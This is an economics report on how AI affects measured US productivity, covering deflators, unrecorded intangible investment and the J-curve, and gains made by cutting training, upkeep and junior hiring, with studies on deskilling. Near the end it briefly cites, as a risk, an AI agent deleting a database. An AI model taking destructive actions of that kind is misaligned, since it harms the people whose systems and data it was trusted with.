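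Imported servers create a further problem because the accounts deflate investment and imports separately. Suppose the investment price index shows a 10 percent quality-adjusted fall in the price of a $3 million server, while the import price index shows no change. Real investment is then about $3.3 million and real imports are $3 million, so measured GDP rises by about $0.3 million without any additional production in the United States. If neither index captures the improvement in quality, GDP is right but the measured capital stock is too small, and growth accounting will later attribute to TFP some output that came from the better server.

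### Dearer computers and software

Computer prices fell for decades, mainly because each generation of machines did more for the money, but they are now rising. Baker reports that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026. 金融界, citing the Federal Reserve paper, reported that consumer prices for a category that includes video, audio and information processing equipment rose nearly 8 percent in the year to March 2026, after falling about 3 percent a year for three years.

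If computer prices rise 13.1 percent in a year, a company that spends $100 million on computers in both years gets about 12 percent less computing equipment in the second. The BEA had already removed price increases from the 37.4 percent growth in information processing equipment. If some of the rise in prices paid for better machines, real investment grew even faster. Shortages more likely explain most of the rise, because data centres have also pushed up the prices of components such as memory chips.

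Software prices are harder to judge, because Carollo and colleagues suggest they may have risen partly because companies have added AI features. Suppose a $100 program gains an AI assistant and now costs $110. Counting the extra $10 as inflation understates real output if the customer values the assistant at $10, but a customer who never uses it is paying 10 percent more for the same program.

New price data can noticeably change the productivity figures. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) revised growth in current-dollar GDP up by 0.6 percentage points, from 5.6 to 6.2 percent, and real growth up by 0.9 points. Lower estimates of price increases therefore account for about a third of the upward revision to real growth. The estimate of consumer price inflation did not change, so the difference probably came from the prices of investment goods or government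 purchases. If the price revision applied entirely to nonfarm business, it accounts for about 0.4 points of the 1.3-point upward revision to productivity growth.

### Whether to credit AI

According to Highfill and Samuels, research attributed more than a quarter of US growth in the mid-1990s and early 2000s to producing information technology and investing in it, but found little evidence of wider gains from using it. If AI is judged the same way, capital deepening that would not have happened without it counts as a contribution from AI to labour productivity, even if the servers only run software that companies already had.

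It is still weak evidence that AI makes people more productive, and TFP is the better measure of that. The 1990s boom also raised TFP directly, because the production of information technology, the largest source of TFP growth, was rapidly becoming more efficient. This effect is probably weaker now because much of the manufacturing takes place in Asia, so efficiency gains there raise other countries' productivity.

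Labour productivity can also overstate the benefit because it ignores depreciation. Suppose $3 million buys either servers that last three years and produce $1.2 million a year, or a warehouse that lasts 30 years and produces $0.3 million a year. The servers lose $1 million of value a year and the warehouse loses $0.1 million, so each adds $0.2 million a year after depreciation. Buying the servers instead of the warehouse would raise measured output by $0.9 million a year without making the country any better off.

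At the rents that Carpinelli and colleagues collected, depreciation would hardly matter. A rack earning $6.4 million a year after running costs would still add more than $5 million after depreciation, and would pay for itself in about a year. Large technology companies' accounts suggest lower returns. The three largest cloud businesses had revenue of about $350 billion over four quarters, which would be an increase of about $70 billion if they had grown by 25 percent. Large technology companies invested more than $275 billion in the first nine months of 2025 alone. This comparison gives little support to a one-year payback across the industry, though it doesn't rule out high returns, because some of the data centres weren't finished and others served the companies' own products.

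If companies stopped replacing their servers, which last three to five years, most of the gain in capital per hour from those servers would also be gone within about that time, even though owners can move older AI chips to less demanding work, as Carpinelli and colleagues point out. Railways, by contrast, went on carrying freight for decades after their investment booms ended.

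## Unrecorded investment and the productivity J-curve

The investment figures include servers but leave out most of what companies spend on learning to use AI, because the accounts treat it as a running cost. A company may retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and clean up its data, and benefit from the results for years. Economists call these results intangible capital, meaning lasting productive assets without physical form. Leaving them out makes productivity look too low while firms are building them, and can make it look too high afterwards.

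### Why a new technology needs reorganisation

The standard precedent is the electric motor. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Many early factory owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts, so they gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, and owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft.

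The economic historian Paul David told this history in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. In Daly's timeline, commercial electric lighting arrived in 1879, and individual motors began to spread in the 1900s but didn't transform factories until the 1920s. She thinks some lenders today are like the factories that replaced the engine but kept the shafts. These lenders use AI to check documents in a loan application, which saves time, but they haven't changed the process itself.

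Changing the process takes work that doesn't produce anything for customers. An insurer that wants AI to settle claims has to convert old files into usable data, decide which claims a person must still check, and train staff to spot the system's mistakes. Syverson explains in his essay for the Economic Innovation Group that when employees redesign an organisation, statisticians count their hours but no output. If the same employees put up an office building, statisticians would count the building as investment and therefore as output. Hiring consultants for the redesign makes no difference, because their fee counts as a purchased input, not as investment.

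The definition of investment has changed before. Highfill and Samuels note that the BEA has counted software as investment only since 1999, and it now counts research and development too. An insurer's spending on a claims program is therefore recorded as investment, but the cost of training staff to use it isn't.

### One firm over three years

Suppose a firm's only recorded input is labour, and it has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of output a year. In the second year, it moves 10 of them from production to redesigning how it operates. In the third year, the new methods work, the 10 return to production, and each worker produces 8 percent more than in the first year.

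The redesign cost $1 million in lost production, so it counts as a $1 million investment. If the new methods lose 40 percent of their value a year and the owners need a 10 percent return, using them costs $0.5 million a year, which is like the rent on a machine.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in production | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Recorded output ($ million) | 10.0 | 9.0 | 10.8 |
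| Unrecorded investment ($ million) | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Cost of using the new methods ($ million) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Measured output per worker ($) | 100,000 | 90,000 | 108,000 |
| True output per worker ($) | 100,000 | 100,000 | 108,000 |
| Measured TFP (year 1 = 100) | 100 | 90 | 108 |
| True TFP (year 1 = 100) | 100 | 100 | 103 |

Measured productivity falls 10 percent in the second year and then rises 20 percent in the third. Actual output per worker is flat in the second year, because the 10 workers are producing something of value that goes unrecorded, and rises 8 percent in the third.

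True total factor productivity (TFP) rose only 3 percent in the third year. Of the extra $0.8 million of output, $0.5 million pays for the new methods, which are an input, and $0.3 million is a gain in efficiency. The whole $0.8 million appears as an efficiency gain in measured TFP because the accounts leave out the new methods.

Labour productivity doesn't have this second problem, because its denominator is hours, which the accounts record. The third-year level of $108,000 is therefore correct, but the growth rate is too high because the second-year figure was too low.

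### The formula

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, turned this reasoning into a general method. It starts from growth accounting with nothing left out:

growth of recorded output + contribution of unrecorded investment = contribution of recorded inputs + contribution of unrecorded capital + true TFP growth

Statisticians see only part of this:

growth of recorded output = contribution of recorded inputs + measured TFP growth

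Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives the error. In the notation of the working-paper version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), with the signs reversed, it is:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (*zI* ÷ *Y*) × growth of *I* − (*rK* ÷ *Y*) × growth of *K*

*Y* is recorded output. *I* is the amount of unrecorded investment in a year, and *z* is its cost per unit. *K* is firms' stock of unrecorded capital, and *r* is the cost of using one unit of it for a year. The first term is the investment missing from output, and the second is the capital missing from inputs.

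The level of investment multiplied by its growth rate equals the increase in investment, and the same is true of capital. Measured TFP growth is therefore too low when the yearly increase in hidden spending exceeds the yearly cost of using the capital that firms have added, and too high when the increase is smaller. The error can change sign while hidden spending is still rising, if the yearly increases have become small enough. Plotted over time, the error dips below zero and then climbs above it, like a J. The same arithmetic works in reverse when firms let such capital shrink, for example by cutting training.

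Unrecorded investment hardly distorts measured labour productivity growth if it is steady, even if it is large. If one worker in 100 moves from production to redesign and stays there, measured growth is about one percentage point too low that year and roughly right the next. For measured growth to be 0.7 points too low every year, firms would have to move about one more worker in 140 each year.

### Estimates for software, computers and research

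Nobody records hidden investment, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from share prices. Suppose a company spends $1 on training for every $1 it spends on computers. Its books show only the computers, but if investors expect the training to pay off too, they will value the company at $2. Comparing many companies' market values with their recorded assets gives an estimate of how much a dollar of each asset adds to market value. Anything above a dollar counts as unrecorded capital or the cost of adjusting to the new asset. The error in TFP growth is then:

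(ratio − 1) × recorded investment as a share of output × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

In an invented example, software investment is 2 percent of output and grows 10 percent a year, while the stock of software grows 6 percent. With a ratio of 3, measured TFP growth is 0.16 percentage points too low. An earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang found a ratio for computers as high as 11.8, with a standard error of about 4. Using 11.8 in the same example raises the error to 0.86 points.

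The 2018 version found that each dollar of research and development capital added about $1.90 to $3.00 to market value, depending on the statistical controls. Yet research hardly distorted measured TFP growth, because companies have invested in it steadily for decades. Investment and capital therefore grow at similar rates, and the last bracket is close to zero.

Software and computer hardware spread later and faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting the related intangibles would have made TFP 15.9 percent higher than the official figure by the end of 2017. Software had the larger effect, and the process was still under way. After 2006, their estimate for software peaks at 0.7 points a year. At that rate, a 15.9 percent gap would take about 21 years to build. Syverson likewise writes that periods of understatement can last well beyond a decade.

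*The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to listed companies in five countries from 2006 to 2020. It found that official figures understated US TFP growth by up to 1.4 points because of software. Adding research and organisational capital raised the largest understatement to 1.6 points, in 2019. The errors were much smaller in France, Germany and Japan. Britain showed a J-curve for organisational capital, with the error reaching 0.8 points and changing sign after 2018.

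Bounfour and colleagues' peak for software in the United States is twice the one Brynjolfsson and colleagues found earlier. Bounfour and colleagues estimated the software ratio statistically, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues chose a range of plausible values. But Bounfour and colleagues' software data were rough, since they assumed that software made up the same share of each company's total assets as the average for its industry. When a country's ratio was below one or otherwise unusable, they replaced it with the five-country figure. They report that setting such ratios to one instead didn't change their conclusions.

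Both studies have a deeper weakness. A company's shares can be expensive because it has well-trained staff, because it faces little competition, or because investors are too optimistic, and the method counts all three as intangible capital. A fall in share prices could therefore shrink the estimated capital even if no company had lost any know-how.

If the estimates are even roughly right, they make it harder to attribute the recent rise in productivity growth to AI. Official TFP growth averaged only 0.6 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, and part of that weakness may reflect unrecorded investment in software. Some of the faster growth since 2022 could then be the delayed return on that software. Bounfour and colleagues themselves attribute the recent acceleration to digitalisation in services. A delayed return would be consistent with growth accelerating before firms were using much generative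 AI. It would also make the 2010s a poor guide to how fast productivity would have grown without AI.

Growth accounting that includes more intangibles also gives software a large role. A talk abstract from MS2Discovery, a research institute at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, attributes half of US labour productivity growth in 2017–24, and half of its 1.2-point acceleration relative to 2012–17, to making and using software, including software research. It presents this as evidence that AI is already visible in the statistics, but the calculation covers all software, and much of the period came before ChatGPT.

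### Looking for an AI J-curve

Brynjolfsson and colleagues first tried to estimate the size of AI's own J-curve with a rough calculation in their 2018 paper. US GDP growth had slowed from 2.72 percent a year in 2000–07 to 2.17 percent in 2010–17, and that 0.55-point drop was equivalent to $107 billion of 2017 GDP. Companies were investing $26 billion to $39 billion a year in AI, so for unrecorded investment to explain the whole slowdown, there would have to be $2.70 to $4.10 of it for every recorded dollar. They called this "not implausible" for 2017, but doubted that AI explained much of the slowdown before then.

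Even that was generous by their own formula, in which only an increase in hidden investment lowers measured growth. Hiding 0.55 percentage points of growth every year would require hidden investment to rise by $107 billion each year, reaching about $750 billion a year after seven years.

The possible effect is larger now. In Furman's figures, spending on computers, communications equipment and data centres rose to 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend in a little over two years. If each extra dollar came with a dollar of unrecorded investment, official figures would have understated GDP growth by about 0.6 percentage points a year. But the one-for-one ratio is a guess. Companies that build data centres do most of the recorded spending, while most of the retraining and reorganising happens at their customers.

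Studies of individual firms avoid some of this guesswork. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau surveys from 2017 and 2021, which covered tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses, according to MIT Sloan. It found that using AI in production reduced productivity and profits at first and raised performance later. Half-finished goods piled up, and the firms bought more robots and cut staff.

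McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that only 22.8 percent of manufacturing plants used any AI in 2021. Plants that were already more productive were no more likely to use it, so the results probably don't just reflect those plants adopting first.

The early losses in these factories differ from the loss in the three-year example, where the firm was as productive as ever in its second year and only the accounts were wrong. A factory with half-finished goods on the floor really is producing less. McElheran and colleagues describe their results as consistent with costly adjustment in core production processes. Costly adjustment and mismeasurement can both produce a dip, but correcting the statistics would remove only the part that comes from mismeasurement. The share-price method can't separate them, because its ratio includes both.

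More recent data show gains. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, measured companies' AI investment by the share of their workers with AI skills. Companies that invested more had faster productivity growth in recent years, but not in the previous decade. Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, reports that where the share of workers with AI skills grew faster by one standard deviation, a typical difference between companies, sales per worker grew 6.2 points more from 2018 to 2024 and TFP grew 7.5 points more, or a little over one point a year.

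The gains came from AI jobs that build what Babina and colleagues call organisation capital, meaning lasting knowledge specific to the firm. Using job descriptions, they classified 58 percent of AI jobs and 31 percent of other jobs as building such capital. Babina writes in a summary, *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* (Robert H. Smith School of Business), that the gains build up over several years and are especially strong at firms that began with little of this capital.

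This looks like the rising part of a J-curve, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that AI was not very useful before 2018 and then improved. If the TFP measure leaves out organisation capital, some of the 7.5 points is the return on an unrecorded input, like the $0.5 million in the example. A company can also raise its sales per worker by taking sales from a rival.

### Can the theory be wrong?

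In January 2026, the economist Alex Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the economy may be on the descending part of the curve. In February, Brynjolfsson told Fortune that it was moving into the harvest phase. Both had much the same national data and could cite the same theory.

Because the J-curve theory predicts low measured productivity at first and high measured productivity later, it can be used to explain any reading. In the three-year example, measured output per worker falls to $90,000 in the second year whether the redesign is valuable or useless. Syverson writes that even persistently slow measured growth would not show that AI was having no effect. He is right about the arithmetic, but someone who believes in the gains could then wait more than a decade for them without admitting a mistake. He also says it is too early to tell with much precision where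 AI is on the curve.

If firms weren't spending on complementary changes, that would count against the J-curve theory, since they can't build hidden capital without doing that work. National accounts don't identify the work, but there are signs of it in training budgets, consultants' fees and job descriptions.

The formula shows how much spending to look for. In the August data, utilization-adjusted TFP fell about 0.4 percent over four quarters. If it really grew 1 percent and hidden AI investment accounts for the difference, that investment must have risen by at least 1.4 percent of business output in a single year. With GDP at about $34 trillion and nonfarm business producing three-quarters of it, the increase would be roughly $360 billion, or the work of one employee in 70, which should be easy to find.

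The evidence so far points to a smaller amount of unrecorded investment. Waddell and Weitz, of the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, report from a survey of executives that AI use is widespread but shallow. Most adopters rent intangible capital from their suppliers instead of building their own. A subscription leaves little out of the accounts, because the supplier records a sale and the customer records a cost. Firms that only subscribe therefore have no unrecorded investment that could explain weak measured productivity. The job descriptions that Babina and colleagues studied do show some firms building their own capital, but a difference between AI jobs and other jobs doesn't show that the total investment is large.

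The other finding that would damage the theory is that early adopters never gain. The evidence on this point is more favourable to the theory, since both the factory study and Babina and colleagues found later gains. Neither tests generative AI alone, and the factory data end before ChatGPT, but they suggest a reasonable deadline for gains to appear. If gains take about four to six years, firms that reorganised around generative AI in 2023 or 2024 should be clearly ahead of similar firms by 2030. If they aren't, the J-curve will no longer be a convincing explanation for the missing gains.

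### Free services to consumers

Many people use AI at home for free or for a small fee. GDP counts what buyers pay, so a free chatbot that helps someone contest a parking fine adds nothing to it directly, though any advertising the company sells does count. Paying customers may also value the service at far more than its price. Economists call the difference consumer surplus, and GDP excludes it by design. Brynjolfsson and others have proposed a companion measure, GDP-B, to estimate these benefits to consumers.

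The unmeasured benefit of using a free chatbot at home does not follow a J-curve. A firm's unrecorded investment later produces goods that it sells, so the missing output eventually leads to recorded output, but the chatbot's benefit goes to the user and may never appear in anyone's sales. This gap is also separate from the deflator problem, which is about how statisticians adjust the prices people do pay.

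The amounts are probably small next to the growth that economists are trying to explain. If 100 million Americans each valued a free service at $10 a month, the benefit would be $12 billion a year, or about 0.04 percent of GDP. At $50 a month, it would be about 0.2 percent. That is the total benefit, not an addition to growth every year. In an earlier study of digital goods in general, Syverson concluded that such gaps were too small to explain the productivity slowdown.

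Highfill and Samuels say that AI is hard to measure when businesses get it free or bundled with other products. If a law firm uses a free chatbot to handle more cases, GDP still includes the extra legal work. As with unrecorded improvements in quality, the errors for the law firm and the AI company cancel in the national total, but a comparison of the two industries would attribute the gain to the wrong one.

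## Output gained by running down skills, staff and maintenance

The J-curve begins when firms give up output now to build capacity that the accounts leave out. Firms can also do the reverse. A company that stops training staff, hiring beginners, reviewing code, writing documentation or servicing machines saves hours immediately but loses capacity later. Statisticians record the saved hours but not the lost capacity, so for the first few quarters the savings can look just like a gain from AI.

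### A firm that stops its upkeep

Suppose a firm has 100 workers. Ninety each make $100,000 worth of products a year, and the other 10 train new staff and maintain the equipment. Recorded output is $9 million, or $90,000 per worker. If the firm dismisses the 10, output stays at $9 million and output per worker rises 11 percent to $100,000, with no new technology.

Suppose that from the third year the neglect lowers output by 4 percent a year, because machines break down more often and nobody passes on the knowledge of people who leave.

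| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers on upkeep | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded output ($ million) | 9.0 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Unrecorded upkeep ($ million) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Measured output per worker ($) | 90,000 | 100,000 | 96,000 | 92,200 | 88,500 |
| True output per worker ($) | 100,000 | 100,000 | 96,000 | 92,200 | 88,500 |

The last row counts upkeep as an investment worth $1 million a year, and productivity calculated this way never rises. Measured productivity, which leaves out that investment, stays above its original level for three years and drops below it in the fifth.

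Growth accounting would not reveal the problem. With a labour share of 0.625, about 4 of the 11 points would appear as capital deepening and the other 7 as growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

The cut can also look good to the firm's owners for a long time. If each worker costs $70,000 a year, dismissing 10 saves $0.7 million a year. The saving exceeds the lost output in the second and third years and roughly equals it in the fourth. The firm isn't cumulatively worse off until the seventh year.

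A single round of cuts raises growth in the national figures only once. To add 0.7 percentage points every year, businesses would have to stop upkeep that takes another 0.7 percent of all hours each year, while the earlier cuts were already lowering output. At the rate of decay in the example, the cuts would add a net 0.7 points to growth in the first year, 0.4 in the second and 0.1 in the third, and they would reduce growth in the fourth. The acceleration since 2022 has lasted longer than that, so it can't come mainly from neglect that does its damage this quickly. If the decay were a quarter as fast, though, the boost would last about ten years.

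### Cutting to meet a profit target

Executives admit to making this kind of cut. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and found that 78 percent had sacrificed long-term value to smooth profits. If profits looked likely to miss a target near the end of a quarter, about 80 percent said their companies might cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance. At technology companies, 90 percent said so. Fifty-five percent said they might delay a new project even at a small cost in value, while only 8 percent said they would change their accounting assumptions. One executive expected to be out of a job after missing the target.

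Company accounts fit these answers. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) compared US public companies whose profits just met analysts' forecasts with those that just missed, using about 11,000 annual records from 1990 to 2018. At the companies that just met the forecast, research spending grew 4.4 percentage points less, and selling, general and administrative spending grew 3.5 points less. Capital spending showed no clear difference, and accounting rules may explain this. Cutting a dollar of research adds a dollar to this year's profit before tax, but cutting a dollar of machinery adds only the first year's depreciation.

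Growth in patents over the next four years was also 23 percent lower at the companies that just met their forecasts. Terry warns that these gaps don't measure the effect of meeting a target, since the two groups may differ in other ways. Healthier companies, for example, can cut research with less harm.

Cutting research lowers recorded output as well as hours, because research counts as investment in the national accounts. Cutting training, documentation or routine maintenance lowers only hours, so it looks like a pure productivity gain. The fall in administrative spending is closer to the second case, though that category also includes advertising and many other costs.

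Terry estimates that short-term pressure slows US growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year through its effect on research, which is small next to the 0.7-point acceleration. The pressure is also decades old, so it could have contributed to faster measured growth since 2022 only if it has increased or if firms have found new things to cut. AI could have caused either change. An executive who has promised investors savings from AI has a reason to cut staff before the tools can do the work those staff did.

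### Skills that people don't build

A firm can also lose skills without any manager deciding to cut them, if staff learn less when AI does the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin tested this in a randomised experiment with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made Python code they had not used before. Half had an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the full answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

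The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified three patterns of use in which people asked for explanations or worked through the concepts themselves, and average scores in these ranged from 65 to 86 percent. In three other patterns, people relied on the assistant to write or fix the code, and average scores ranged from 24 to 39 percent. But the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

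AI agents, which edit code directly, leave the user even less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small browser game, some with an agent and the others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they understood their own code much less. All the students then had to add features without an agent. The agent users did only slightly better, and they did worse after allowing for the better code they started with.

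The agent also hid differences in ability. Among students using the chatbot, stronger programmers produced better first versions, but with the agent almost everyone's first version was good. A manager who judges staff only by finished work could therefore miss a loss of understanding until something breaks.

Neither experiment lasted long enough to show how workers' skills change over a year, and other trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes a trial with 211 participants in which an AI assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, with most of the gain lasting at least a week. It also reports that AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations in trials totaling 1,222 participants. The gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations,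 and the losses among people who asked for solutions. Whether a tool builds or erodes skills at a firm may therefore depend on how its workers use it.

### Detection rates in colonoscopy

Experienced workers may also lose skills they already have, and the best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent across 1,443 procedures. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients or the season could also explain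 the fall.

A larger Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows the percentage of procedures in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
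|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' results after using AI were about the same as before, so they had neither kept the gain nor lost skill. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed.

In the Polish study, the odds of detection after exposure to AI were an estimated 0.69 times their earlier level. For experienced doctors in Norway, the plausible range was 0.76 to 1.12. A loss as large as the Polish estimate therefore looks unlikely for the Norwegian group, but a smaller one is possible. The comparison is rough because the Norwegian trial counted polyps and the Polish study counted adenomas.

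Even a real loss of unaided skill lowers detection only when the AI is off. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1 percent of patients when they used AI and 46.6 percent when they didn't, a gain of 12.5 percentage points. If doctors gained 12.5 points with AI and lost 6 points without it, overall detection would improve as long as they used AI in more than about a third of procedures (6 ÷ 18.5). Productivity statistics that count procedures would show neither the gain nor the loss, because they count a colonoscopy the same way whether or not the doctor misses a growth.

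### Faster code and harder maintenance

Software can deteriorate in a similar way when a team writes code faster than it can check and simplify it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. Cursor is a code editor with an AI agent that can change many files at once.

In the first month after adoption, the projects added three to five times as much code as they otherwise would have, but this gain disappeared after two months. On average after adoption, automated checks gave 30 percent more warnings of possible faults, and a measure of how hard the code is to understand was 42 percent higher. Both increases persisted after the gain in code added had disappeared.

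Larger projects naturally have more warnings and more complexity. After allowing for size and other changes in the projects, He and colleagues found that Cursor had no clear effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9 percent. They also found that greater complexity slowed later work, but complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the early gain. They suspect that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and used it less. The fading of the speed gain is therefore only partly evidence of depletion.

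Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and AI agents have improved greatly since. Open-source volunteers can also abandon a tool more easily than employees can, and they may review code less thoroughly.

*Echoes of AI* (2025) found no such harm in an experiment. Developers with AI help had a median completion time 30.7 percent shorter than those without it. Other developers, working without AI, then changed the code and were not significantly slower when it came from AI users. The result shows that faster work doesn't have to produce worse code, though a single handover may be too short a test for problems that build up over months.

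Developers seem to spend less time on activities that spread knowledge through a team when they use AI. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers compared their work with and without AI. They reported that with AI they read less documentation, talked through problems with colleagues less, reviewed other people's code less and got less feedback on their own. They reported little change in how much they wrote code or fixed bugs. Spending less time searching documentation may only be a benefit. A drop in reviews and conversations is more worrying, because these help colleagues learn how the code works and catch mistakes before release.

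The timing of corrections also affects measured productivity. If an employee uses AI to save 10 hours on a report and a colleague spends 15 hours correcting it in the same quarter, measured productivity falls that quarter. If the corrections come two quarters later, it rises first and falls afterwards. If a household customer corrects the report instead, the 15 hours are not counted.

### Beginners whom firms don't hire

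Hiring fewer beginners also raises output per hour at first. Suppose an accounting firm has 10 senior accountants who each produce $100 an hour and two juniors who each produce $50. Each junior takes up a fifth of one senior's time, so the 12 accountants produce $1,060 an hour, or about $88 each. Without the juniors, the 10 seniors produce $1,000, or $100 each. Output per hour is 13 percent higher, although the firm produces less. Output suffers years later, when the seniors retire and nobody has learned to do their work.

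One firm can avoid that cost by hiring people its rivals have trained, but not all firms can do this at once. A firm that trains beginners also risks losing them to a rival, so every firm has a reason to train too few.

Employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners for work that AI can do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and divides occupations into fifths by AI exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

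The gap came from less hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs didn't leave at a higher rate. It was largest in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where they mainly use it to assist their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of the other possible causes. The table shows the change in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, after allowing for each factor.

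| Factor allowed for | Relative change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 |

Higher interest rates explain almost none of the gap on this test, although the measure of sensitivity to rates predates 2020 and may not describe office work well. Accounting for education halves the gap. Something other than AI could have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI could also have caused this part of the gap, if it is best at replacing knowledge learned in formal education.

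Earlier over-hiring explains some of the longer decline. Employment in exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to other jobs early in the pandemic and has since fallen about 30. But that gain had already disappeared by November 2022, and the relative decline continued for more than three years afterwards.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. From 2022 to 2024, it was about 13 points in the payroll data but about 2 in a large national survey, an estimate statistically indistinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the decline.

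Even if the payroll figures are taken at face value, the missing beginners can explain only a small part of the productivity acceleration. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the exposed occupations in November 2022. A 19 percent shortfall in that group is at most about 1.2 percent of all workers. If the missing workers would have produced half as much per hour as the average, their absence raised average output per hour by about 0.6 percent over three and a half years, or less than 0.2 percentage points a year. The true effect is probably smaller because many of them will have found other work, although the time senior staff no longer spend teaching would add something to it.

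Any loss of future capacity would hardly show in the figures yet. A 23-year-old whom a firm didn't hire in 2023 would be only 26 in 2026, and probably not yet in a senior role.

### Cuts that are real savings

Some skills and routines are worth losing. Accounting software spared professionals much of their hand calculation, and those professionals moved on to work such as finding better tax strategies, as Shen and Tamkin note. They also expect that remembering the exact syntax of code will matter less, and they left code writing out of their quiz because an AI query can easily correct syntax errors.

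Pressure to meet short-term profit targets can also remove waste. In Terry's model, managers like to overspend on research because it enlarges the business they run. The targets restrain them, which raises the average company's value by about 1 percent. Some of the cuts therefore benefit the owners, but society still loses because research also benefits people outside the company.

In the example of the 100 workers, dismissing the 10 would be a lasting gain if they had been maintaining something the firm no longer needed, or if they had been idle, as in labour hoarding. AI might also take over useful upkeep. Suppose it does so for a subscription of $200,000 a year, which reduces the firm's recorded output. The table compares measured output per worker in each case.

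| | Before the cut | First year after | Fourth year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work was unnecessary | $90,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| AI does the work | $90,000 | $97,800 | $97,800 |
| Nobody does the work | $90,000 | $100,000 | $88,500 |

In the first year, the firm that neglects its upkeep looks more productive than the firm that has successfully automated it.

Better AI makes the second case more common. If an agent can reliably maintain a program, it matters less that the programmer doesn't fully understand it. The remaining risk is that the agent fails or isn't available. Balepur and colleagues mention outages, confidential work and serious errors, such as an agent deleting a database. A firm can keep a few people who understand the system for those occasions, but it then has to train their successors.

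### Indicators of depletion

Rework and defect rates can show neglect earlier than output does. A firm can record how many hours its staff spend correcting work from previous months and how many faults customers report. Both should stay low if AI is doing the upkeep well and rise if nobody is doing it. For software, warnings per thousand lines of code are more informative than the total number of warnings, since the Cursor projects had more warnings largely because they had more code.

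Outages are harder to interpret because serious ones are rare, and a neglected system can run for years before it fails. The time staff take to repair a fault may be a better guide, since it depends on whether anyone still understands the system.

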